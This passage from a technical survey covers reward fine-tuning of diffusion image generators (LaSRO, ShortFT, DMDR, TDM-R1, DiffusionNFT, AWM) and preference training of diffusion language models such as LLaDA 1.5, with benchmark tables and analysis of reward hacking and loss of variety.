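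The short chain did not prevent reward hacking. Training used no KL penalty, and the trained model produced very similar backgrounds on the aesthetic task. Fewer steps also limited the reward the model could reach.

### What breaks at one or two steps

*Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* (Jia, Nan and colleagues, 2024) found that these methods become much less effective when the chain is cut to two steps, and identified three problems.

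Few-step models allow almost no exploration. A two-step consistency model adds noise only once after the start, and a one-step model never does, so images generated from the same starting noise barely differ.

The last step is also deterministic, so it has no likelihood for a policy gradient to use. Leaving out one step in 50 hardly matters, but in a two-step model DDPO's formula leaves out half of the generation process.

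The third problem is that a small change in the noisy image can greatly change the finished picture and its reward. A long chain divides this sensitivity among many steps. If one jump magnifies a small change a hundredfold, ten equal steps each magnify it only about 1.6 times to reach the same total. The long chain therefore also makes policy gradients easier to estimate.

Diffusion-DPO and other methods based on the denoising loss also make images from few-step models blurry. Minimizing squared error trains the network to predict the average of all the clean images that could have produced a given noisy one. At high noise this average is blurry, and an ordinary sampler sharpens it over many steps. A two-step model has to produce a sharp image almost immediately, and training with the denoising loss destroys this ability.

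Jia and colleagues avoid both likelihoods and the denoising loss. Their method, LaSRO, trains a second network, the surrogate reward model, to rank the generator's latents as the real reward would. The surrogate is differentiable even if the real reward isn't, so its gradient can train both steps. Training alternates between improving the generator and updating the surrogate on the new images.

The methods were tested on a consistency model distilled from SSD-1B, a smaller version of SDXL. ImageReward was both the training reward and the evaluation metric.

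| Training | Steps | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.609 |
| None | 2 | 0.781 |
| *RL for Consistency Models* | 2 | 0.830 |
| PSO, a version of DPO for distilled models | 2 | 0.821 |
| LaSRO | 1 | 0.946 |
| LaSRO | 2 | 0.998 |

LaSRO's improvement at two steps was more than four times as large as that of either policy-based method.

### A few-step model as a shortcut

In *ShortFT*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2025) use a distilled model during training but keep the original for generation. They aim to send the reward gradient through the entire denoising chain, which AlignProp and DRaFT had to shorten to get good results. They replace long stretches of Stable Diffusion 1.5's 50 steps with single jumps by Hyper-SD, a four-step model distilled from it. This makes the chain short enough that it doesn't need gradient checkpointing.

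The jumps don't reproduce the original steps exactly, particularly in fine detail. ShortFT therefore trains in four stages, each restoring more of the original chain. It also uses separate LoRA weights for different parts of the chain. After training, the model generates images in its usual 50 steps.

Guo and colleagues gave each method six hours on two A800 GPUs. The table shows the HPSv2 reward and, from separate runs, a symmetry measure where lower is better.

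| Method | HPSv2 (26.91 before) | Symmetry (0.853 before) |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 33.13 | 0.418 |
| DRTune, which reaches early steps with a partial gradient | 32.79 | 0.207 |
| ShortFT | 33.88 | 0.138 |

On HPSv2, ShortFT was only slightly better than DRaFT-LV, which uses only the last step. This advantage shrank by more than half when all steps shared the same LoRA weights. On symmetry, which depends on the layout of the whole picture, both methods whose gradients reached the early steps did much better. How much truncating the gradient hurts performance therefore depends on what the reward measures.

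A longer run raised the HPSv2 score to 35.97, but applying the reward directly to Hyper-SD yielded only 32.92. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to capacity that Hyper-SD lost in distillation. This explanation implies that developers should align the original model before distilling it, but later results suggest otherwise.

### Aligning and distilling at the same time

Preference training can be combined with distribution matching distillation (DMD), which trains a student to produce the same distribution of images as its teacher. DMD adds noise to the student's images and compares two networks' estimates of the score, the direction in which images become more probable. One network is the teacher, and the other, usually called the fake score model, continually learns the distribution of the student's images. The difference between their estimates gives the direction in which to move the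 student's images towards the teacher's distribution.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, show how this fits with preference training. Let the target be the teacher's distribution tilted towards high rewards, $\tilde p(x)\propto p_{\mathrm{teacher}}(x)\,e^{\kappa r(x)}$, where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the reward. Then

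$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,\tilde p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{teacher}})-\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)]+\text{constant}$$

Minimizing this amounts to optimizing the KL-penalized objective used for language models, with the teacher as the reference model. DPOK had to replace the penalty on finished images with a stricter one on denoising trajectories, because the density of an image is intractable. DMD needs only the gradient of the log-density, which diffusion networks already estimate. It uses this gradient on images with noise added, so it approximates the penalty on finished images without computing any likelihood.

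In *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the penalty matters. They distilled Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, then trained it on a reward. Without the distillation loss, the training reward kept rising, but the reward on new prompts levelled off and the score on a separate test of prompt-following collapsed. When they kept the loss, both test scores improved.

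DMDR combines distillation with alignment and also weights the early distillation by reward. On an H100 GPU, the few-step model took 0.43 to 1.21 seconds to generate a batch of training images, compared with 9 to 11 seconds for the multi-step model. DMDR reached an HPS score of 31.42, compared with 31.06 for the aligned multi-step model and 30.42 for that model after distillation.

The results on SDXL were less favourable to few-step models:

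| Model | Steps | HPS | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50 | 27.1 | 22.11 |
| SDXL with ReFL | 50 | 33.2 | 22.81 |
| Distilled only | 4 | 28.6 | 22.15 |
| Distilled, then trained with PSO | 4 | 29.9 | 22.26 |
| DMDR | 4 | 33.0 | 22.71 |
| DMDR | 1 | 32.0 | 22.85 |

DMDR nearly matched the aligned 50-step model and did much better than preference training after distillation. Hyper-SD's low score in *ShortFT* may therefore be partly due to training on the reward without a distillation loss, rather than to a permanent loss of capacity. *Guiding Distribution Matching Distillation with Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that distillation alone limits a student to the quality of its multi-step teacher, which is another reason to add a reward.

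### Four-step models in 2026

Rewards that aren't differentiable remained difficult. In *TDM-R1*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a standard reinforcement learning loss for diffusion models to a four-step model's distillation loss and got blurry images, as Jia and colleagues' analysis would predict. The paper's solution is again a surrogate reward, in this case a diffusion model that scores noisy versions of an image with an approximate log-likelihood ratio much like Diffusion-DPO's.

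The generator is deterministic, so each noisy version leads to exactly one finished image. The program can therefore give every step the reward of that image without averaging over other possible images. The surrogate learns to separate the better half of each group from the worse half, and its gradient trains the generator. When Luo and colleagues added randomness to the sampler, training was slower and the final result was worse.

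One version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained for GenEval and another for rendering text in images. The number of network passes includes the extra ones for guidance.

| Model | Passes | GenEval | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 63% | 59% | 0.87 |
| Distilled | 4 | 61% | 55% | 0.99 |
| *Flow-GRPO*, trained on GenEval | 80 | 95% | – | 1.03 |
| TDM-R1, trained on GenEval | 4 | 92% | 59% | 1.11 |
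| TDM-R1, trained on text | 4 | 67% | 95% | 1.09 |

TDM-R1 came within three points of Flow-GRPO on GenEval while using a twentieth of the passes. Each kind of training also improved the other skill slightly. Luo and colleagues also distilled a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled model improved quickly at first, then levelled off below TDM-R1.

The short chain reduces the compute needed to generate images, but it reduces total training compute by a smaller proportion because TDM-R1 involves five diffusion networks: the generator, its teacher, the fake score model, the surrogate and the surrogate's reference copy.

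Huang and colleagues train a four-step chain with two kinds of gradient. The first three steps are random, so a policy gradient can train them. The last step is deterministic and has no likelihood for a policy gradient to use, so they send the reward's gradient directly through it, which requires a differentiable reward. They report that a four-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model trained this way beat the nine-billion-parameter version on most benchmarks, using 4 steps to the larger model's 50.

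## DiffusionNFT and related methods: reinforcement learning on re-noised images

DDPO and Flow-GRPO save every noisy version of an image to score the individual denoising steps. Two methods published in September 2025 keep only the finished image. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Diffusion Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, and *Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of the same name (AWM). Both can use any sampler to generate images. They then score the images, add fresh noise as in pre-training, and train with the ordinary denoising loss. The reward determines whether the loss pulls the model towards an image or pushes it away.

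### A mirrored prediction for bad images

DiffusionNFT generates a group of images for each prompt with a sampling model, a slowly changing copy of the model in training. It converts each reward $R$ into a weight between 0 and 1:

$$r=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{R-\bar R}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

Here $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $Z$ sets the scale, so an image with average reward gets a weight of one half. Zheng and colleagues interpret $r$ as the probability that an image belongs to an imaginary set of good images rather than a set of bad ones.

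Suppose someone trained one flow matching model on the good set and another on the bad set, with velocities $v^+$ and $v^-$. The sampling model's velocity would always lie on the line between them:

$$v_{\mathrm{old}}(x_t)=\alpha(x_t)\,v^+(x_t)+\big(1-\alpha(x_t)\big)\,v^-(x_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of good images among those that could have produced $x_t$. This line gives a direction for improvement, from bad through average to good. Training two extra models would be cumbersome, so DiffusionNFT builds both predictions from the one model it trains:

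$$v_\theta^+=v_{\mathrm{old}}+\beta\,(v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{old}}),\qquad v_\theta^-=v_{\mathrm{old}}-\beta\,(v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{old}})$$

The negative prediction mirrors the positive one on the other side of $v_{\mathrm{old}}$. (The coefficient $\beta$ is again unrelated to the KL penalty.) After adding noise $\epsilon$ to a finished image $x_0$, the program has the usual flow matching target, $v=\epsilon-x_0$, and minimizes

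$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[r\,\lVert v_\theta^+-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^--v\rVert^2\Big]$$

Fitting the mirrored prediction to a bad image moves the real prediction the opposite way. Multiplying out the squares makes this visible. With $\delta=v_\theta-v_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $e=v-v_{\mathrm{old}}$,

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\beta^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2-2\beta\,(2r-1)\,\delta\cdot e+\lVert e\rVert^2\Big]$$

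The middle term moves the velocity towards images that scored above average and away from those that scored below. The first term limits how far the velocity moves, so the loss has a minimum. Diffusion-DPO's loss, by contrast, can keep falling as the model gets worse at denoising the rejected image.

Suppose two images are equally likely to have produced a certain $x_t$. The good one has $r=1$ and a target velocity of 1, the bad one has $r=0$ and a target velocity of −1, and $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ is 0. With $\beta=1$, both terms of the loss reduce to $(v_\theta-1)^2$, so the minimum is at the good image's velocity. With $\beta=0.1$, the minimum is at 10, far beyond that velocity. Zheng and colleagues use both settings, the smaller one for faster learning. The model presumably never reaches 10, because the program keeps updating the sampling model and generating new images.

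Flow-GRPO had to add randomness to the sampler because a deterministic step has no transition density. DiffusionNFT doesn't use this density. The images in a group differ because they start from different noise, and DiffusionNFT adds the noise for training after generating them. It can therefore use a fast deterministic solver. Using one also improved the results in Zheng and colleagues' tests, especially with PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise. Sample quality matters because the reward model scores the samples and the diffusion model trains on them.

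After each round, the sampling model moves part of the way towards the trained model. Copying the trained model outright gave fast early progress and then a collapse, while very small updates were stable but too slow. Zheng and colleagues start with nearly complete updates and make them smaller as training proceeds.

### What the 25-fold figure measures

Zheng and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT trains 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in wall-clock time, depending on the reward. Both methods trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 512 × 512 pixels on the same rewards, with LoRA corrections of the same size, 48 groups of 24 images per round and 10 sampling steps.

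Guidance was not the same in the headline comparison. Flow-GRPO used it and needed more than 5,000 iterations to reach 95% on GenEval. DiffusionNFT did without, which lowered its starting score from 63% to 24%, and still reached 98% in about 1,000 iterations. Zheng and colleagues also trained both methods from the model without guidance:

| Reward | Flow-GRPO | Iterations | DiffusionNFT | Iterations |
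|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 97% | 4,000 | 98% | 1,000 |
| Text on signs | 96% | 1,000 | 97% | 150 |
| PickScore | 23.62 | 4,000 | 24.03 | 2,000 |

DiffusionNFT reached slightly higher scores with one-seventh to one-half as many iterations. Both methods score 1,152 images per round, so DiffusionNFT should reduce the number of reward queries by about the same factor.

A round of DiffusionNFT takes about as much compute as a round of Flow-GRPO. Generating a group of 24 images in 10 steps takes 240 forward passes. Zheng and colleagues train at all ten noise levels, which takes another 240 forward and 240 backward passes, plus 240 forward passes through the sampling model. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to 1,200 forward passes, the same as for Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty. Guidance would roughly double Flow-GRPO's total. Most of a large speed-up must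 therefore come from learning more per image.

### Noisier targets in DDPO

AWM starts from a policy gradient that treats the finished image as one action. Instead of the image's log-likelihood, it uses the negative denoising loss, an ELBO with simplified weights. For a newly generated image with advantage $A$, it follows the gradient of

$$-A\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2$$

This lowers the denoising error on good images and raises it on bad ones. A penalty keeps the velocity close to that of a moving average of the model.

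DiffusionNFT's gradient has the same form while the trained model still equals the sampling model, with $2r-1$ in place of the advantage. The two methods therefore begin with nearly the same update, although Zheng and colleagues call theirs likelihood-free and Xue and colleagues describe theirs as using an approximate likelihood. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also groups the two methods in one family, despite their different derivations.

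Xue and colleagues argue that DDPO does something similar with a worse target. DDPO raises or lowers the likelihood of a slightly cleaner image $x_s$ given $x_t$. Xue and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, raising this likelihood amounts to learning to denoise $x_t$ with $x_s$ as the target instead of the clean image $x_0$. Both targets are correct on average, but $x_s$ has a higher variance.

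A one-number "image" shows by how much. Let $x_0$ follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $t=0.5$, so $x_t=0.5\,x_0+0.5\,\epsilon$. The network should predict the average noise $\epsilon$ for a given $x_t$. The clean target is $\epsilon$ itself, and once $x_t$ is known its variance is 0.5. The noisy target contains only the noise added between $s$ and $t$, scaled up to estimate the whole. In these units, the formula that Xue and colleagues derive for the extra variance becomes

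$$\frac{(1-t)^2s^2}{t^2(1-s)^2-s^2(1-t)^2}$$

| Target at $t=0.5$ | Step length | Variance | Samples needed for equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, $s=0$ | – | 0.5 | 1 |
| $s=0.40$ | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| $s=0.45$ | 0.05 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| $s=0.49$ | 0.01 | 12.5 | 25 |

A step of 0.1 corresponds to a ten-step sampler. The extra variance also depends on the noise level, and at $t=0.9$ the same step length makes the target 21 times as variable as the clean target. Shorter steps have noisier targets, but a longer chain has more targets to average, so the extra variance affects the estimate from each network pass more than the estimate from each image. This fits the earlier estimate that a longer chain doesn't by itself make a policy gradient noisier.

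The effect is much larger in real images. Xue and colleagues added noise of standard deviation 4.92 to CIFAR-10 images and measured a variance of 126 for the clean target and about 96,000 for the noisy one. Models they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and small ImageNet images also took longer to reach a given quality with noisy targets. These experiments test the argument in pre-training, where there are no rewards. In reinforcement learning, the proof applies to the average gradient at the model that generated the images, and it does not account for errors from finite steps.

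### The speed-up of AWM

Xue and colleagues measured AWM's speed-up in GPU-hours. In their main experiments, they dropped guidance, generated images in 14 steps with a more efficient solver, and trained on six noise levels per image. Their earlier experiments used the same sampling settings as Flow-GRPO, including guidance. The table shows both sets of experiments for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

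| Reward | Flow-GRPO, GPU-hours | AWM, GPU-hours | Speed-up | Speed-up with Flow-GRPO's sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | – | – | 16.5× | 8.0× |
| Text on signs | 416 | 22 | 19.1× | 23.6× |
| PickScore | 956 | 28 | 34.7× | 10.5× |

On FLUX.1-dev, the speed-ups were 8.5-fold for text and 6.8-fold for PickScore. The last column is the fairest test of the training loss because it excludes gains from the solver and from dropping guidance. The speed-up there is still at least eightfold.

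A speed-up also depends on the target score. AWM reached a PickScore of 23.1 in 28 GPU-hours, but it needed 992 GPU-hours in total to reach 24.0. The whole Flow-GRPO run took slightly less than that and ended at 23.0.

### Smaller gains in an independent comparison

*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler separately on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and measured the time needed to reach 95% on GenEval with eight H100 GPUs.

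| Likelihood estimate | Sampler | Speed relative to Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO from the finished image | Random, about 40 steps | 1.24× |
| ELBO from the finished image | Deterministic, 10 steps | 4.68× |

Both versions needed about the same number of prompts, considerably fewer than training on trajectories. But the random sampler needed extra steps to produce clean images, which offset most of that saving. Re-noising thus both improves the learning signal and allows the use of a sampler that needs fewer steps.

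The fastest version took under 90 GPU-hours, half as long as DiffusionNFT. The reported speedups imply that DiffusionNFT was only about 2.3 times as fast as Flow-GRPO in this comparison. Choi and colleagues' AWM model scored 89% on GenEval and 80% on text, well below the 98.5% and 96% that Xue and colleagues report. DiffusionNFT's advantage over Flow-GRPO is better established than the size of that advantage. In *ReNFT* (Bao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), DiffusionNFT reached 95% on GenEval after 300 training steps, while Flow-GRPO reached 80% after the same number.

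The choice of policy gradient loss hardly mattered. Models trained with four different losses, all using the ELBO and a deterministic sampler, scored between 94% and 96% on GenEval. Choi and colleagues conclude that the quality of the likelihood estimate matters most. If so, the missing likelihood was a real obstacle, and a better approximation largely removed it.

The details fit this explanation poorly. Flow-GRPO's step likelihoods are exact, yet it learns more slowly. Among the ELBO versions, the one with the theoretically correct weights, $(1-t)/t$, was unstable, while simpler weights worked well. Xue and colleagues also got better results with a weight of 1 or $t$, and in DiffusionNFT a weight of $1-t$ led to collapse. Success seems to depend on a low-variance denoising loss with enough weight on the noisy levels, whether or not the loss approximates the likelihood closely. Pre-training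 followed the same pattern in 2020, when Ho and colleagues got better pictures by dropping the ELBO's weights. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) studies the choice of weights more carefully, rescaling each set to the same initial loss so that shifting weight between noise levels doesn't also change the loss's overall size.

### What differs from reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression also multiplies the denoising loss on finished images by a weight based on the reward. It performed worse than DDPO in 2023 and made no progress in Flow-GRPO's comparison, which raises the question of why such similar methods now do better.

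Reward-weighted regression and AWM differ mainly in the sign of their weights. Suppose four images have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. With exponential weights, reward-weighted regression trains on them in proportion to 0.24, 1, 1 and 4.1, so it still teaches the model to imitate the worst image. AWM uses the advantages themselves as weights, as Xue and colleagues point out, so the two average images have no effect and training pushes the model away from the worst one.

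Zheng and colleagues tested this by removing the negative half of DiffusionNFT's loss. With $\beta=1$, the remaining loss is reward-weighted regression on fresh images, with $r$ as the weight. Rewards collapsed almost immediately. In language models, by contrast, training only on good answers is a strong baseline.

The collapse likely happens because $r$ equals $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2r-1)$, and the constant $\tfrac12$ trains the model to imitate its own average output. That would be harmless if the samples followed the model's distribution exactly, but images generated in a few steps contain errors, which the model would learn again in every round. The negative half of the loss cancels the constant. *DiffusionART* (2026), which builds on DiffusionNFT, notes that the remaining weights, $2r-1$, sum to zero over a group unless some rewards are clipped.

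Fresh images matter too, but they aren't enough. DiffusionNFT and AWM generate new images every round, and AWM uses each batch for a single update. But in 2023, reward-weighted regression still did not match DDPO when trained on fresher images, and Zheng and colleagues' collapsed run used images just as fresh as those in the successful runs.

These results help explain why DDPO beat competing methods in 2023. Its advantage could have come from its exact step likelihoods or its negative weights. DiffusionNFT and AWM keep the negative weights but not the exact likelihoods, and they learn faster than Flow-GRPO, so the negative weights probably mattered more.

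### Extensions in 2026

Researchers soon applied the approach to other models. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) adapts DiffusionNFT to generators that predict the average velocity over an interval and can therefore cross it in one step. *RoboFFT* (2026) trains robot controllers that generate movements by denoising. It replaces the likelihood ratio with a ratio of ELBOs, and acknowledges that the two differ by the change in the gap between ELBO and likelihood. VeRL-Omni, an open training library, includes a DiffusionNFT script for the image model Qwen-Image.

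### Reward hacking and loss of variety

Faster training doesn't make the reward more reliable. When Zheng and colleagues trained only on GenEval, the model's PickScore ended at 21.92, below the 22.34 of the original model with guidance. *GARDO* (2025) also found that plain DiffusionNFT lowered scores on metrics that weren't used in training. A KL penalty largely prevented this but slowed learning so much that the model reached only 72% on GenEval after 400 steps.

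*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that models trained with and without a KL penalty had similar faults once they reached the same reward, so the penalty mainly delayed them. Flow-GRPO's results with the penalty were more favourable. The difference may depend on how long training continues after the reward stops measuring anything useful.

Another remedy is to train on several rewards. Zheng and colleagues used five in alternating stages, and one model reached 94% on GenEval and 91% on text after 1,700 iterations. It scored 1.49 on ImageReward, which was not a training reward, compared with 0.85 for the original model with guidance. *Explicit Critic Guidance* also found that using several rewards reduced and delayed hacking, but the shortcuts returned with long enough training.

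To measure the loss of variety, Bao and colleagues generated 12 images from different starting noise for each of 100 prompts. They computed the average distance between them with DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity.

| Model | PickScore | Variety | GenEval | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.73 | 0.242 | 65% | 0.339 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.90 | 0.122 | 80% | 0.176 |
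| DiffusionNFT | 23.51 | 0.119 | 95% | 0.149 |
| ReNFT | 23.26 | 0.189 | 94% | 0.231 |

Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT both lost about half of the variety. Bao and colleagues write that the collapse is most severe under the fastest method, but with PickScore the two methods' losses are nearly equal, and DiffusionNFT has the higher reward. The comparison is imperfect because the original and Flow-GRPO models used guidance, which tends to reduce variety. After training on GenEval, DiffusionNFT took a visible shortcut on counting prompts by putting objects on plain white backgrounds, which makes them easier for the detector to separate and count.

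ReNFT, the repair method in the last row, trains a collapsed DiffusionNFT model for 50 more steps. It generates two images from the same starting noise. For one, the original model performs every third denoising step. For the other, the trained model performs every third step with an empty prompt, which exposes the biases it has learned regardless of the prompt. Scores from the reward model normally determine which image to pull towards and which to push away from, but ReNFT ensures that at least half of the images it pulls towards are ones the original model helped generate. This recovered more than half of the lost variety with PickScore and over two fifths with GenEval, while lowering the reward by about 1%. The collapsed model could therefore still generate the missing kinds of image, but had become unlikely to do so.

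## Diffusion language models: the same obstacle with text

Image generators differ from ordinary language models in their data, benchmarks and the size of their research fields, as well as in how they generate. Comparing diffusion language models with ordinary ones removes most of these differences. Diffusion language models generate text by denoising, but they answer the same prompts, can learn from the same preference pairs and can be evaluated on the same benchmarks. If the lack of a tractable likelihood held back preference training for image generators, it should hinder it for diffusion language models too.

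### Filling in hidden words

Most diffusion language models use masked diffusion, which adds noise by replacing tokens with a mask symbol. The forward process picks a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability $t$. The network predicts the masked tokens from the remaining ones.

To generate an answer, the sampler starts with a mask in every position. At each step the network predicts all the hidden tokens at once, and the sampler reveals some of them, often those with the most confident predictions. Revealed tokens usually stay fixed. Ordinary language models are called autoregressive because they write from left to right.

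The best-known open model of this kind is LLaDA, released in February 2025. It has eight billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens and then on 4.5 million prompts with answers.

### One text, many orders

A masked diffusion model can reach the same text by revealing its tokens in many different orders. Take the two-word answer "New York", with these invented predictions:

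| Order | Predictions | Product |
|---|---|---|
| "New" first | 0.5 for "New", then 0.8 for "York" | 0.40 |
| "York" first | 0.2 for "York", then 0.9 for "New" | 0.18 |
| Both in one step | 0.5 for "New" and 0.2 for "York" | 0.10 |

A perfectly consistent network would give the same product for both one-word-at-a-time orders, but real networks are not perfectly consistent. If the sampler chooses between these two orders at random, the probability of "New York" is the average of the two products, 0.29. A 500-token answer has 500! such orders, a number with more than 1,100 digits, so no program can add up the probabilities for all of them.

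However, *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading models reveal tokens by a fixed rule, such as starting with the position where the model is most confident, rather than in random order. Only one order can then produce a given text, and a program can find it by replaying generation with the correct tokens filled in. If the rule always starts with the first word, the probability of "New York" is exactly 0.40. Deterministic image samplers also have only one path to each output, but text needs no divergence calculation.

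The exact calculation takes one network pass per generation step. A 500-token answer revealed one token at a time therefore takes 500 sequential passes, compared with one for an autoregressive model. Turok and colleagues use the exact calculation for evaluation. Preference training would also require computing gradients for all these passes, and the trained and reference models might reveal the same text in different orders.

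The ELBO, the usual substitute for the exact likelihood, can be misleading. Scoring multiple-choice answers with the exact likelihood instead raised LLaDA's accuracy on all six tests, by an average of 2.5 or 4.2 points depending on the sampler. In DPO, some of this error cancels because the method uses likelihood ratios between the trained model and the reference model.

### The noise from random masking

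For masked diffusion, the ELBO is the average log-probability over all one-at-a-time orders. A program can estimate it without generating anything. It picks a number $l$ between 1 and the answer's length $L$, hides $l$ random tokens and runs the network once:

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{l,\;\text{mask}}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\,\text{hidden}}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid \text{visible tokens},\,x)\right]$$

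In the "New York" example, the ELBO is −1.32, slightly below the true log-probability for random order, $\ln 0.29\approx-1.24$. But a single estimate is −0.21 if the program hides only "New", −0.45 if it hides only "York" and −2.30 if it hides both.

Longer answers make the estimates much noisier. If the program hides one token out of 500, it multiplies that token's log-probability by 500, so a token with probability 0.99 gives an estimate of −5 and one with probability 0.1 gives −1,151. The original method, which hides each token independently and divides by $t$, has the same average but is even noisier than hiding exactly $l$ tokens, according to Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*.

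*LLaDA 1.5* replaces the four log-likelihoods in DPO with four of these estimates. The preference score for an answer pair is

$$s=\beta\Big(\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y_w)-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big]-\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(y_l)-\mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(s)$, as before.

### Right on average, wrong in the loss

The estimated score is correct on average, but its noise biases the DPO loss because the loss is curved. Suppose the true score of a pair is 2, so the model already ranks the pair correctly, and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. The size of a DPO update is proportional to $\sigma(-s)$, where $s$ is the score.

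| Error in the score | Possible estimates | Average loss | Average weight of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| ±1 | 1 or 3 | 0.181 | 0.16 |
| ±3 | −1 or 5 | 0.660 | 0.37 |

The average score is 2 in every row, but with errors of ±3, the average loss is five times too large and the pair gets three times as much weight as it should. Training therefore puts too much weight on a pair that the model has already learned. Adding more preference pairs averages out random variation between updates, but only a more precise score for each pair removes this bias.

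### More samples and shared masks

The LLaDA 1.5 team reduced the noise in their ELBO estimates in three ways. They drew eight random masks per estimate instead of one. They drew each mask at a different noise level, since several masks at the same level provide less information. And they used the same masks for the trained model and the reference model when scoring the same answer.

Sharing masks helps because the score depends on the difference between the two models. The models are identical at the start of training, so shared masks give a difference of exactly zero, while separate masks give the difference between two unrelated errors, each of which can be in the hundreds.

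The team trained LLaDA for one pass over 350,000 preference pairs. The table shows how the noise and benchmark results varied depending on the estimate used. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and Arena-Hard rates chat answers.

| Training | Variance of score | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
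|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.6 | 49.4 | 62.2 | 10.0 |
| 1 mask | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 masks at one noise level | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 masks at four levels | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 masks at eight levels | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 masks at four levels, not shared | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

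Using more masks improved all four scores, but using just one gave about a third of the final gain on GSM8K and four fifths of the gain on Arena-Hard. A noisy likelihood therefore weakened preference training without preventing it.

The last row is harder to reconcile with the theory. Without shared masks, the variance of the score rose a thousandfold, but the model lost less than a point on GSM8K and had the best Arena-Hard result. The *LLaDA 1.5* paper suggests that separate masks may expose the model to more varied data. The gradient column suggests a simpler explanation. The weight $\sigma(-s)$ always lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much a very inaccurate score can distort an update. The variance of the gradient rose only about fourfold, to roughly the level with one mask.

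Estimating a likelihood with eight masks takes about eight times as much computation as using one mask, or as computing an autoregressive model's exact likelihood. Even so, the LLaDA 1.5 team reported that the whole preference stage took less than 0.5% as much computation as pre-training. The gains also depend on the data. The team selected answers with a reward model and replaced some of them with answers from stronger language models, so LLaDA could improve partly by learning from those models' answers.

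### Single ratings

Jindal and colleagues, at LinkedIn, applied KTO, which learns from single ratings, to LLaDA. For each answer, their method, ELBO-KTO, estimates $\hat r$, the difference between the trained model's ELBO and the reference model's, and minimizes

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\sigma\big(\pm\beta\,(\hat r-\hat b)\big)\Big)$$

with a plus sign for good answers and a minus sign for bad ones. The weight $\lambda$ can correct for an unequal number of good and bad answers. The original KTO sets the baseline $b$ with an estimate of the KL divergence, which would be very expensive here. Jindal and colleagues use the average $\hat r$ of the current batch, which requires no extra network passes. Subtracting it raised the win rate by 5 to 9 percentage points in three different settings.

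They trained one model on about 13,500 rated answers from kto-mix-14k and another on UltraFeedback-Binary, whose 61,100 pairs they split into single ratings. The language model GPT-4o mini compared each trained model's answers with those of the original LLaDA. They showed it each pair of answers in both orders and counted ties as half a win to get the adjusted win rates below.

| Answers compared with the original LLaDA's | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback-Binary |
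|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| Preferred answers in the dataset | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| Rejected answers in the dataset | 47.3% | 40.0% |

A second judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave similar results, 63.8% and 62.2%. ELBO-KTO did better than LLaDA 1.5 with far less data, but its training and test prompts came from the same datasets, whereas LLaDA 1.5 was trained on a different mix. The comparison therefore doesn't show that single ratings work better than pairs. On GSM8K, the UltraFeedback-trained model improved from 79.5 to 82.8, and its scores on four other tests changed by less than a point.

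### One sample at 100 billion parameters

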